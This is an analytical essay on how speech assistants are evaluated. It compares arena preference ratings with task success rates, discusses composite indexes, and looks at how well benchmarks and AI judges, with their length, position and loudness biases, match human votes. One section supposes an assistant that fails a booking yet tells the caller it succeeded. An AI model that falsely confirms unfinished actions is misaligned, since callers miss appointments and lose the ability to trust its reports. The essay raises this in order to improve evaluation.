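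People could judge their own full-duplex conversations if an arena compared whole conversations instead of single replies. The Speech Agent Arena already has participants make the same assigned call to two systems. Under Gan and colleagues' design, each person could instead talk freely to one randomly chosen assistant and then score it. That design would need many more conversations to distinguish assistants of similar quality, and the scores wouldn't show whether an assistant lost points for interrupting too often or for giving poor answers. Scripted tests could help identify the cause, since they measure interruptions separately.

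## Does the preferred assistant also complete the task?

The Speech Agent Arena's task success rate is the share of eligible conversations in which the system took the correct final action. It covers the 15 scenarios that require an action, such as booking an appointment. In September 2026, participants liked Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal best, but it completed only 74.6% of these tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 High completed 94.7%, more than any other system, but ranked ninth in preference.

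The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' September leaderboard and its newest one, from early December. The December version gives no confidence intervals and leaves out cascades.

| System | Rating, September | Success, September (95% interval) | Rating, December | Success, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live Minimal | 1046 ± 30 | 74.6% (69–79) | 1078 | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High | 1014 ± 29 | 71.8% (66–77) | 1063 | 73.1% |
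| Gemini 3.8 Live | – | – | 1063 | 94.6% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | – | – | 1062 | 94.8% |
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | – | – | 1051 | 93.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 (anchor) | 1000 | 85.1% (81–89) | 1000 | 87.9% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | – | – | 993 | 88.5% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | – | – | 984 | 59.9% |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | 917 ± 27 | 57.1% (51–63) | 974 | 62.7% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 High | 892 ± 27 | 91.5% (88–94) | 954 | 91.2% |
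| Gemini 4 Live (High) | – | – | 949 | 90.8% |
| Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime | 797 ± 27 | 29.1% (24–35) | 816 | 29.5% |
| ElevenLabs Agents (cascade) | 937 ± 28 | 90.5% (87–93) | – | – |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 High | 908 ± 28 | 94.7% (92–97) | – | – |

By December, some newer systems did well on both measures. Gemini 3.8 Live and Grok Voice 3.0 were within 16 rating points of the leader and completed almost 95% of their tasks, while the leader completed about 75%.

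Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. If *d* is the difference between a system's rank for preference and its rank for success, and *n* is the number of systems, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

In the published figures for September's 21 systems, the correlation between preference and task success is 0.29. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 20% of the time. For the 25 systems in the December table, the correlation is 0.42, and the corresponding probability is about 4%. The 4% figure overstates the evidence because the 25 entries come from only seven companies and several are the same model with different settings.

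The two settings of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live also have a large influence. Without them, the December correlation rises to 0.68. Removing entries after seeing the result can be misleading, but the weak agreement seems to come largely from this one model, which people like but which often fails to complete the task.

### How success is checked

In Artificial Analysis's methodology, two AI judges assess each conversation. The first reads the transcript and the participant's instructions to decide whether the conversation should count. It excludes conversations in which the participant abandoned the task, refused to give information that the system reasonably requested, or never asked for the action, as well as those whose transcripts are too damaged to assess. A conversation still counts if the participant skips steps that don't affect the action, such as asking about prices.

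The second judge compares the participant's final spoken request, even if it differs from the instruction card, with a log of the system's tool calls. To pass, the system must have made every required call with the correct details and taken no unwanted final actions. If Joanne, the patient in the dental scenario, accepts Thursday morning because the earlier mornings are full, the booking must be for Thursday morning. A system can still pass if its first booking attempt fails and it then books correctly, but it fails if the software accepts a booking for the wrong time.

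For the interval around each success rate, Artificial Analysis uses the Wilson formula. With a success rate *p* from *n* eligible conversations and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

This formula can't produce a limit above 100%, unlike the simpler one for a win rate. The widths of the September intervals imply that most systems had around 300 eligible conversations.

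The intervals don't account for mistakes by the judges, and Artificial Analysis doesn't report how often the judges agree with people. The exclusions could also help a bad system. If a participant hangs up in frustration before asking for an appointment, the first judge may attribute the failure to the participant, and it then doesn't count against the system. Such problems seem unlikely to explain a gap as large as the 20 percentage points between Grok and Gemini in September.

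The other 20 scenarios have no comparable check. If a system quoted the wrong price for a family swim, the participant would not catch the error and the success rate would not reflect it.

### A booking that only sounds finished

People prefer some systems that often fail to complete the task. Artificial Analysis suggests that one reason is that a conversation can sound successful even when the final tool call failed.

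The dental scenario shows how this could happen. Suppose Joanne gives her member number and asks for Tuesday at 9:30am. The system looks up her record, finds that the time is taken and offers Wednesday at 9am. Joanne accepts. The system still has to call the booking tool with the time and her name, because agreeing on a time in conversation doesn't book the appointment.

The assistant might fail to call the tool, ignore an error message, or book Thursday by mistake. In each case it can still say, "You're booked for Wednesday at nine", and Joanne hears what she would have heard after a successful booking. Her instructions tell her to have the day and time read back, but this doesn't help if the assistant repeats what it said earlier instead of checking the booking. A real patient would discover the mistake on Wednesday, but the participant playing Joanne votes a few minutes after the conversation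 and never learns of it.

An honest system could even lose votes. Artificial Analysis instructs the dental receptionist to tell the caller about any error and work with them to resolve it. A system that does so may take longer and seem less competent than one that falsely confirms the booking.

Wrong details may be especially hard to notice. *FDB v3 demo*, a results page for a test of tool use in spoken conversation, scores six systems separately on choosing the right tool and giving it the right details. All six scored lower on details. GPT-Realtime, the most accurate overall, scored 0.876 out of 1 for choosing tools and 0.680 for details. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), the abstract of a talk on τ-Voice's simulated service calls, also describes small distortions in a conversation growing into tool-calling errors.

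Participants will notice other failures, such as a receptionist who keeps asking for the same number or says booking is impossible. Artificial Analysis doesn't report what share of failed conversations sounded successful, so it isn't clear how much of the mismatch those conversations explain.

### How much could success move a rating?

Even if participants noticed every failure, the two rankings might not agree closely. The rating covers all 35 scenarios but the success rate covers only 15, so most of the votes come from conversations with no task to complete.

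Suppose that participants always vote for the successful system when only one succeeds, and otherwise choose at random. If systems A and B succeed independently in shares *a* and *b* of their conversations, A's win rate in the scenarios with tools is

½ + *a*(1 − *b*)/2 − *b*(1 − *a*)/2 = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2.

If all 35 scenarios are equally common, A's overall win rate is therefore

½ + (15/35) × (*a* − *b*)/2.

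In September, Grok's success rate was 20.1 percentage points higher than Gemini's. Under these assumptions, Grok would win 54% of battles, a lead of only 30 rating points. Gemini was actually 138 points ahead. Gemini's voice and timing could therefore have outweighed its failures even if participants had noticed all of them. The weak correlation alone doesn't show that participants miss failures.

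The two versions of Eleven Realtime make a better comparison because their response delays are nearly equal and they probably sound alike. In December, the Max version completed 88.5% of its tasks and the Mini version 59.9%. If participants had noticed every failure, Max should have led by about 43 points, but it led by only nine.

This suggests that many of Mini's failures went unnoticed, but it isn't conclusive. If the December ratings are about as uncertain as those in September, the margin of error on the nine-point gap is around 38 points, so a true gap of 43 points is still just possible.

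### Does the vote follow success within a round?

A better test would compare the two systems within each round, where the same participant attempts the same task with both. Artificial Analysis could take the rounds in which exactly one system succeeded and count how often the participant chose it. If participants can't tell which system succeeded, or don't care, the successful one should win about half the time after adjusting for differences between the systems.

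That last condition matters because the more reliable system may also have a worse voice. The Bradley–Terry model can allow for this in the same way as it allows for formatting in style control:

P(A chosen) = σ(β_A − β_B + δ(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

Here *s* is 1 if the system succeeded in that conversation and 0 if it failed, and δ measures how much success adds to its chance of winning a round.

Artificial Analysis probably already has enough data to test whether voters prefer the system that completes the task. The September table covers roughly 7,200 battles, of which about 3,100 would involve tools if the scenarios were equally common. With an average success rate of 76.5%, around 1,000 of those should have one success and one failure. If the successful system won 60% of such battles between otherwise equal systems, about 190 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

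Even a clearly positive δ could come from failures that were obvious during the conversation. To test its explanation, Artificial Analysis would have to separate failures in which the system claimed to have finished from other failures. The explanation is right if people usually avoid systems that fail openly but are indifferent to those that falsely claim success.

Artificial Analysis also calculates separate ratings for the scenarios with tools. Comparing those ratings with task success would put both measures on the same kind of task, but it would still compare averages rather than individual conversations.

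### When people can see the result

In the HUMANS study, Gan and colleagues had participants talk with an assistant for up to ten minutes. They designed each task that required actions so that the software could measure its completion and show it to the participant. Participants' satisfaction had a correlation of 0.78 with how effective they thought the assistant was.

This fits the idea that people care about success when they know about it. But the same person gave both scores on the same form, straight after the conversation. Someone who enjoyed talking to an assistant may score it highly on everything, which would produce a strong correlation even if the outcome had little influence. The 0.78 correlation is also based on perceived effectiveness rather than recorded completion, and it includes conversations that had no action to complete.

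The averages for each model show a different pattern from the correlation between individual scores. Ranking the seven models by how natural they seemed gives the same order as ranking them by overall satisfaction, while ranking them by effectiveness swaps two pairs of neighbours. Seven models are too few to show much, but this is a reason not to assume that effectiveness would decide a leaderboard once people could see how effective each model was.

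A firmer test would be to show the outcome to a random half of participants and hide it from the rest. If recorded success affected satisfaction more among those who saw the outcome, the difference would indicate how much seeing it matters.

### Putting success into the ranking

After each conversation, the Speech Agent Arena could also show participants the outcome, such as "Booked: Wednesday, 9:00am, Joanne Mitchell" or "No booking made". Votes would then be closer to the opinion a real customer eventually forms.

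However, participants who learn that only one system completed the task may vote for it almost automatically. The votes would then largely duplicate the success rate and contain less information about what the conversation was like. Artificial Analysis could collect one vote before revealing the outcome and another afterwards, but some people would stick to their first choice to be consistent.

Artificial Analysis now publishes success rates next to preference scores. This doesn't produce an overall winner, but readers can set their own minimum success rate. A dental clinic might rule out every system below 90% and choose the most preferred of the rest. In December, that would have been Gemini 3.8 Live, with Grok Voice 3.0 one point behind. If the clinic's calls resembled the arena's tasks, Gemini 3.8 Live would fail about five times in 100 bookings, compared with 26 for Gemini 3.1 Flash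 Live Minimal.

The clinic should still test the system on its own calls, because success depends heavily on the task. Gemini 3.8 Live completes 94.6% of the arena's tasks but only 30.1% of τ-Voice's simulated customer-service tasks, according to Artificial Analysis.

The third option is to combine the measures. The Artificial Analysis Speech to Speech Index gives equal weight to four scores: preference, task success, τ-Voice and a set of spoken reasoning questions. Artificial Analysis kept these weights when it recalculated the arena's results in December. It first converts a rating *R* into the expected percentage of wins against a system rated 800:

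100 / (1 + 10^((800 − *R*)/400)).

Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of its leaderboard, rated Gemini 3.8 Live at 1074 in November. The model's published index of 74.5 is the average of that rating, converted to 82.9, and its scores of 93.2 for task success, 30.1 for τ-Voice and 91.7 for reasoning.

A single score is convenient, but it depends on an unstated judgement about how much each measure matters. Near a rating of 1000, ten rating points change the score about as much as one percentage point of task success. A clinic might give up more than ten rating points to avoid one lost booking in 100, while someone who mainly wants an assistant to chat with might not.

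Although the index weights its four scores equally, scores that vary more between systems have more influence on the ranking. In November, τ-Voice scores ranged over about 65 points among the systems in the index, compared with roughly 35 for each of the other measures. τ-Voice, which uses simulated customers, therefore affected the order more than the human votes did.

The index and the preference ratings can rank assistants differently, though readers can easily mistake the index for a measure of preference. In October, Riley (2026) reported on the technology news site SiliconANGLE that Grok Voice 3.0 had scored higher on the index than its rivals from OpenAI and Google. In the November table, three Google entries had higher preference ratings than Grok, although Grok was ahead of all three on the index.

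The choice of components can also reverse the order of two models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the index in June, the index combined reasoning, τ-Voice and a test of turn-taking, with no human votes. GPT-Realtime-1.5 scored 72.0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live High scored 69.5. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced the turn-taking test, where Gemini was much weaker, with preference and task success. Gemini then scored 72.0 and GPT-Realtime-1.5 70.3, although their reasoning and τ-Voice results had not changed.

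## How well do benchmarks and AI judges predict the votes?

Collecting votes takes time and money, so a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a model in a week can't run an arena for each. A static benchmark or an AI judge could replace the votes if it ranked models as people do. This partly works for text models. Li and colleagues cite correlations above 0.8 between Chatbot Arena's results and popular text benchmarks, such as the exam questions in MMLU, but they found much weaker correlations for speech.

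### Twenty benchmarks, six systems

Li and colleagues compared Talk Arena's votes with scores on 20 speech datasets. One of their measures was Kendall's τ, which checks two rankings pair by pair:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. No dataset had a τ above 0.33. Talk Arena's six systems make 15 pairs, so the best dataset's ranking matched the voters' order on ten pairs and reversed it on five.

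With only six systems, τ would have to reach 0.87 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, which allows only one pair of systems to be out of order. The highest Spearman rank correlation was 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so one of the datasets could still be a good predictor.

However, they give little reason to think so. Among 20 random rankings of six systems, at least one would have a τ above 0.33 about 95% of the time. The datasets overlap a lot, since five underlying components account for 95% of the variation in their scores, but even with only five random rankings, at least one would have a τ above 0.33 about half the time.

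Averaging the scores shows where the disagreement comes from. Li and colleagues group the datasets into 14 tasks. The table averages the scores for 13 of them and leaves out transcription, which they score by errors.

| System | Place in the votes | Average benchmark score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper and Llama 3 (cascade) | 1 | 33.5 |
| DiVA | 2 | 35.4 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 46.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4 | 41.9 |
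| Qwen2-Audio | 5 | 40.8 |
| Typhoon | 6 | 37.7 |

The voters' two favourites, the cascade and DiVA, have the lowest benchmark averages, which makes τ −0.2. The other four systems come in the same order in both columns. Writing style may explain the mismatch. The cascade and DiVA write most like text chatbots, and Talk Arena's voters read the answers. Most of the 13 tasks ask a model to pick a label, such as the speaker's accent or whether a remark is sarcastic, so they don't reward good writing. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because four systems would fall into the same order by chance one time in 24, and it is easy to find a pattern by setting two systems aside after seeing the result.

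### What the regression explains

Several benchmarks together might predict votes better than any one alone. To test this, Li and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts which of two systems a voter will choose. For each benchmark, it uses the difference between the systems' scores *s*, divided by their total size:

(*s*_B − *s*_A) / (|*s*_A| + |*s*_B|).

The benchmarks explained 30% of the variation in preferences. The figure rose to 99% when the regression could also adjust for each system's identity, but that adjustment works much like a Bradley–Terry strength, so it would fit the votes well whatever the benchmarks measured.

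The 30% is also hard to interpret. Once the scale is fixed, six systems differ in only five independent ways, and the regression uses both the benchmarks and the adjustments to explain the same five differences. Li and colleagues didn't test the regression on any system it hadn't been fitted to, so the figure doesn't show how well it would predict votes on a new model.

Two benchmarks had a clearly positive effect. Public-SG-Speech tests question answering. Its creators wrote the questions from transcripts, so a system can answer them from the words alone. The same is true of most questions that Talk Arena's voters asked. The other benchmark asks models to guess a speaker's age, and every model did worse than chance.

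A result below chance can arise because the score, which averages results over the age bands, heavily penalises a model that keeps giving the same answer. The listed chance score of 14.3 implies seven bands. If these were equally common, a model that always chose the same one would score 3.6. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model varied its answers. Li and colleagues likewise suspect that the test measures systematic biases rather than an ability to judge age.

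The paper describes these as two out of 20 datasets, but it removed 15 variables before fitting the regression because they overlapped too much with others. That seems to have left about five, so the regression could not estimate separate effects for the other datasets.

### Why HUMANS found a closer match

Gan and colleagues found a much stronger relationship in HUMANS, where people rated seven models after talking to them. The models' average scores on 40 benchmark tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with overall satisfaction.

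Part of the contrast with Talk Arena comes from the use of different measures. The 0.85 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it can't be compared directly with τ. The same 40 tasks put 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the right order, which gives a τ of 0.62, still well above the −0.2 for Talk Arena's averaged tasks.

HUMANS also used different tasks, including dialogue, calling software functions and response delay. Most of the conversations had a set goal, so the benchmark resembled what people then did with the models. The conversations also lasted several turns, and participants heard the answers, so a model that wrote well-formatted text had less of an advantage than in Talk Arena. The GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen families appeared in both studies, but in different versions. Because the studies differed in all these ways, their results don't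 show which difference mattered most. Scoring both groups of models on both sets of tasks would at least separate the effect of the benchmarks from the other effects.

GPT-4o mini in a cascade also did better in people's ratings, where it came third, than on the HUMANS benchmark, where it came fifth. Benchmarks may therefore underrate cascades, though this is based on only one cascade from each study.

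The correlation of 0.85 is also uncertain because it comes from only seven models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.27 to 0.98, so the true relationship could be weak or nearly perfect. Removing Ultravox, which came last by a clear margin on both measures, lowers the correlation to 0.72.

### From 0.85 to 0.98

Gan and colleagues then trained a regression to predict satisfaction from a model's scores on individual test items:

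predicted satisfaction = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

Each *x* is the model's score on one item, and each *w* is the weight the regression learns for that item. The method is ridge regression, which keeps the weights small to limit overfitting. With 100 carefully chosen items, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.98.

This figure is inflated. In each round, the researchers trained the regression on six models and then calculated the correlation over all seven, so six of the seven points were training data. A regression with 100 weights can fit six ratings almost exactly.

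Based on the published ratings, a method that memorised six models' ratings and guessed their average for the seventh, without looking at its test results, would have an average correlation of 0.91 over the seven rounds. The useful baseline for 0.98 is therefore 0.91, not zero. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that the absolute values are inflated and use them only to compare one set of items with another.

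In a fairer check in their appendix, they trained the regression on five of the seven models and used it to predict which of the other two models people had rated higher. They repeated this for all 21 possible pairs.

| Test items | Correct without learned weights | Correct with learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen items | 82.8% | 88.3% |
| 100 random items | 83.0% | 75.7% |
| Full benchmark (about 16,000 items) | 81.0% | 85.7% |

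On the full benchmark, learning the weights raises the number of correctly predicted pairs from 17 to 18 out of 21. With the 100 chosen items, the gain is also about one pair, averaged over different selections. With random items, learning the weights made the predictions worse. The check isn't completely blind, because the method for choosing items used the benchmark scores of all the models, including the two being compared, though not people's ratings of those two. Reweighting may well help, but a gain of one pair is weak evidence that it does.

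The small test sets are useful even without the weights. Running the full benchmark on 18 models took about 1,520 hours of GPU time and $2,400 in fees, while 50 chosen items gave scores that correlated at 0.93 with the full results. A developer can therefore get most of the benchmark's information with less GPU time and money, though the small sets also miss whatever the full benchmark misses about people's preferences.

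### How often AI judges agree with people

An AI judge can compare the actual answers to a new question, which a benchmark score can't do. In the pilot for *S2S-Arena*, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same winner as the human annotators in 83% of 432 comparisons, and Qwen 2.5 Omni did so in 73%. The researchers also report Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

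Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, about 50% when there are two choices and no ties. This gives a κ of 0.66 for Gemini and 0.47 for Qwen.

The 83% agreement is not very impressive, because the pilot's six systems had widely spread ratings, from 714 to 1365. If all pairs were equally common, a judge that ignored the recordings and always chose the higher-rated system would agree with people about 81% of the time. *S2S-Arena* then used Gemini to rank ten systems whose top three were within 15 points of one another. Agreement on pairs with very different ratings is little evidence that Gemini put those three in the right order. It would help to know how often Gemini agrees with people when the two systems have similar ratings.

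### How often people agree with one another

Two annotators in the pilot independently judged a tenth of the comparisons and agreed on 36 of 43 (83.7%). With so few comparisons, the 95% interval is about 70% to 92%.

Disagreement between people limits how well anything can predict a vote. Suppose a share *p* of people prefer answer A. Two people chosen at random will agree with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²,

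while the best possible predictor always names the majority's choice. If 80% prefer A, two people agree 68% of the time and the best predictor is right 80% of the time. So a predictor can beat the agreement between two people, but only up to a point. If people agree 83.7% of the time, the limit is between 84% and 91%, depending on whether disagreement is concentrated in a few evenly split comparisons or spread over all of them. Gemini's 83% is already close to that range, so better judges would have little room to improve on this test.

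People agree far less when they can declare a tie. In *Hearing Between the Lines*, Chandra, Miller and colleagues (2026) had two students relabel comparisons from *S2S-Arena* and from SpeakBench, a set of requests that often call for a particular way of speaking. Only 237 of the 496 SpeakBench comparisons had a winner in both the old and new labels. The labels matched in 93% of those, but agreement fell to 67% when ties were counted.

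A second independent rating of a smaller sample, with "both good" and "both bad" as separate options, matched the first 60% of the time on SpeakBench and 75% on *S2S-Arena*. These figures come from very few people, but much of the disagreement seems to be about whether there is a winner.

*S2S-Arena* had required its annotators to pick one of the two answers, so its votes don't record when both were bad. In the relabelled set, both were bad in 181 of 314 comparisons (58%). AI judges also struggle to recognise such pairs. In Chandra and colleagues' tests, a judge that received the audio named a winner in 71% of the cases where the student had found both answers bad, even though it could have chosen "both bad".

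Disagreement between a judge and voters matters less for a ranking than for a single vote, because random errors average out. Suppose model A wins 60% of votes against model B, and a judge reverses 30% of those votes at random. A then wins 54%. A still ranks above B, but it takes about six times as many comparisons to establish that order.

This is why a judge with mediocre accuracy can still rank systems well. In *AudioJudge*, Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with 508 human judgements of 13 systems on SpeakBench. Their best method asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge the words, the sound quality and the manner of speaking separately, then took a majority vote. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the human ranking. But errors average out only if they don't consistently favour one system, and many of the known errors could do so.

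### Do the judges use what they hear?

Some AI judges make little use of sound. When Manakul and colleagues asked GPT-4o Audio which of two recordings was spoken faster, it was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, while people were right 78% of the time. Giving it examples and joining the recordings into one file raised its accuracy to at most 64%. *Human or Machine?*, which tested whether people could tell speech systems from human speakers, also found that standard AI models were unreliable judges. Dedicated scoring programs can also be unreliable. The naturalness scores in Girard and colleagues' experiment did not predict which voice people wanted to talk to.

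Chandra and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict the original human labels, once from the audio and once from transcripts. On SpeakBench, it was right 51% of the time with the audio and 60% with transcripts. On S2S-Arena, it was right 79% of the time with either. The researchers conclude that the original labelers gave too much weight to the words. But the same results would appear if people had voted on the sound and the judge had failed to detect it. This second explanation has some support, because when judging only the manner of speaking on SpeakBench, the audio judge matched the new labels 21% of the time, while guessing would give 25%.

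The researchers' own method, TRACE, gives a text model the transcript and measurements of pitch, loudness, speed, emotion and sound quality. On SpeakBench, it matched the new overall labels 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the audio judge and 60% agreement between two human ratings. The higher figure doesn't make TRACE a better judge than a person. The researchers wrote a separate rule for each dataset to combine the judgements, so TRACE could follow the intended standard more consistently than a second rater did.

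### Length, position and loudness

Manakul and colleagues tested whether AI judges prefer longer answers, using pairs of answers that people had rated as tied. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena conversations read aloud by a speech synthesiser. When one answer was at least five tokens longer, GPT-4o Audio chose the longer one 49% of the time and the shorter one 38%, and called the rest ties. Three Gemini models also favoured longer answers.

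GPT-4o Audio judged each pair in both orders, as a test of position bias. On the spoken Chatbot Arena answers, it chose the first answer in both orders for 9% of pairs and the second in both orders for 4%. The bias was far larger on harder questions about sound. When asked which recording was faster, it chose the second one in both orders 49% of the time. *MTalk-Bench* also reports length and position biases in its AI judges.

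In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) changed one property of a recording at a time. Five AI judges compared each changed clip with the original in both orders, and 15 listeners judged a sample of 60 pairs. To test loudness, the researchers raised the volume of 80 synthetic sentences by six decibels. To test wording, they used 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one fuller. To test emotion, they used recordings of ten people reading the same 20 sentences in neutral, happy, sad and angry voices.

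The table gives the share of comparisons won by the clip named first, counting a tie as half a win.

| Comparison | AI judges, average | AI judges, range | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louder or original volume | 58% | 54–62% | 61% |
| Fuller or concise wording | 71% | 57–85% | 55% |
| Happy or neutral voice | 53% | 47–60% | 41% |
| Sad or neutral voice | 40% | 33–56% | 22% |

Fuller wording won 70% of comparisons even against a concise clip padded to the same length, so the preference for it was not simply a preference for longer clips. The concise clip won only 41% of comparisons against its original version when lengthened with silence, and 46% when lengthened by repeating its words.

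Huo and colleagues call the preference for louder clips a shortcut, because turning up the volume doesn't improve the speech. But the human listeners preferred louder clips too, slightly more strongly. Winning 61% of comparisons is worth nearly 80 rating points on an arena's scale. The listeners heard only 12 pairs that tested this and were rating naturalness and sound quality, so the effect on an arena's votes could be quite different. Still, any arena with spoken replies should play them at equal volume.

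A judge's explanations don't reliably reveal these biases. UniSRM chose the louder clip 58% of the time, but its explanations mentioned naturalness, prosody and quality, and never used words such as "loud" or "volume". Telling a judge to ignore length also does little to reduce length bias. With that instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro's preference for fuller wording fell only from 70.1% to 69.5%.

### Does training on votes remove the biases?

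Training a judge on votes mostly copies the voters' biases, because it treats each vote as the correct answer. If people choose the louder of two otherwise identical clips, a judge that learns to do the same will match more votes. High agreement with votes also can't show that a finished judge is free of this bias, because preferring louder speech raises its score.

In HUMANS, GPT-4o mini Audio completed 56% of the steps in conversations that required actions and Qwen 3 Omni completed 37%, but people gave Qwen a higher satisfaction score (3.73 compared with 3.52). The difference in satisfaction is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, a predictor that matched people's ratings perfectly would rank the model that completed fewer steps higher.

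Votes are more useful for finding biases in AI judges that people don't share. Listeners had no clear preference for fuller wording, so Huo and colleagues' comparison showed how much weight the judges gave it. The comparison needed controlled pairs because fuller wording often comes with more information in ordinary answers. Position bias is easier to deal with because a developer can run every comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie.

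To rid an AI judge of a bias that voters share, a developer needs some examples whose correct answers don't come from votes. For example, two copies of a recording at different volumes should tie on quality, whichever one listeners choose. The developer can also check the software's log to see whether an assistant made a booking. A judge trained on both these examples and votes would probably agree with voters a little less often, so agreement with votes shouldn't be the only test of whether the judge has improved.
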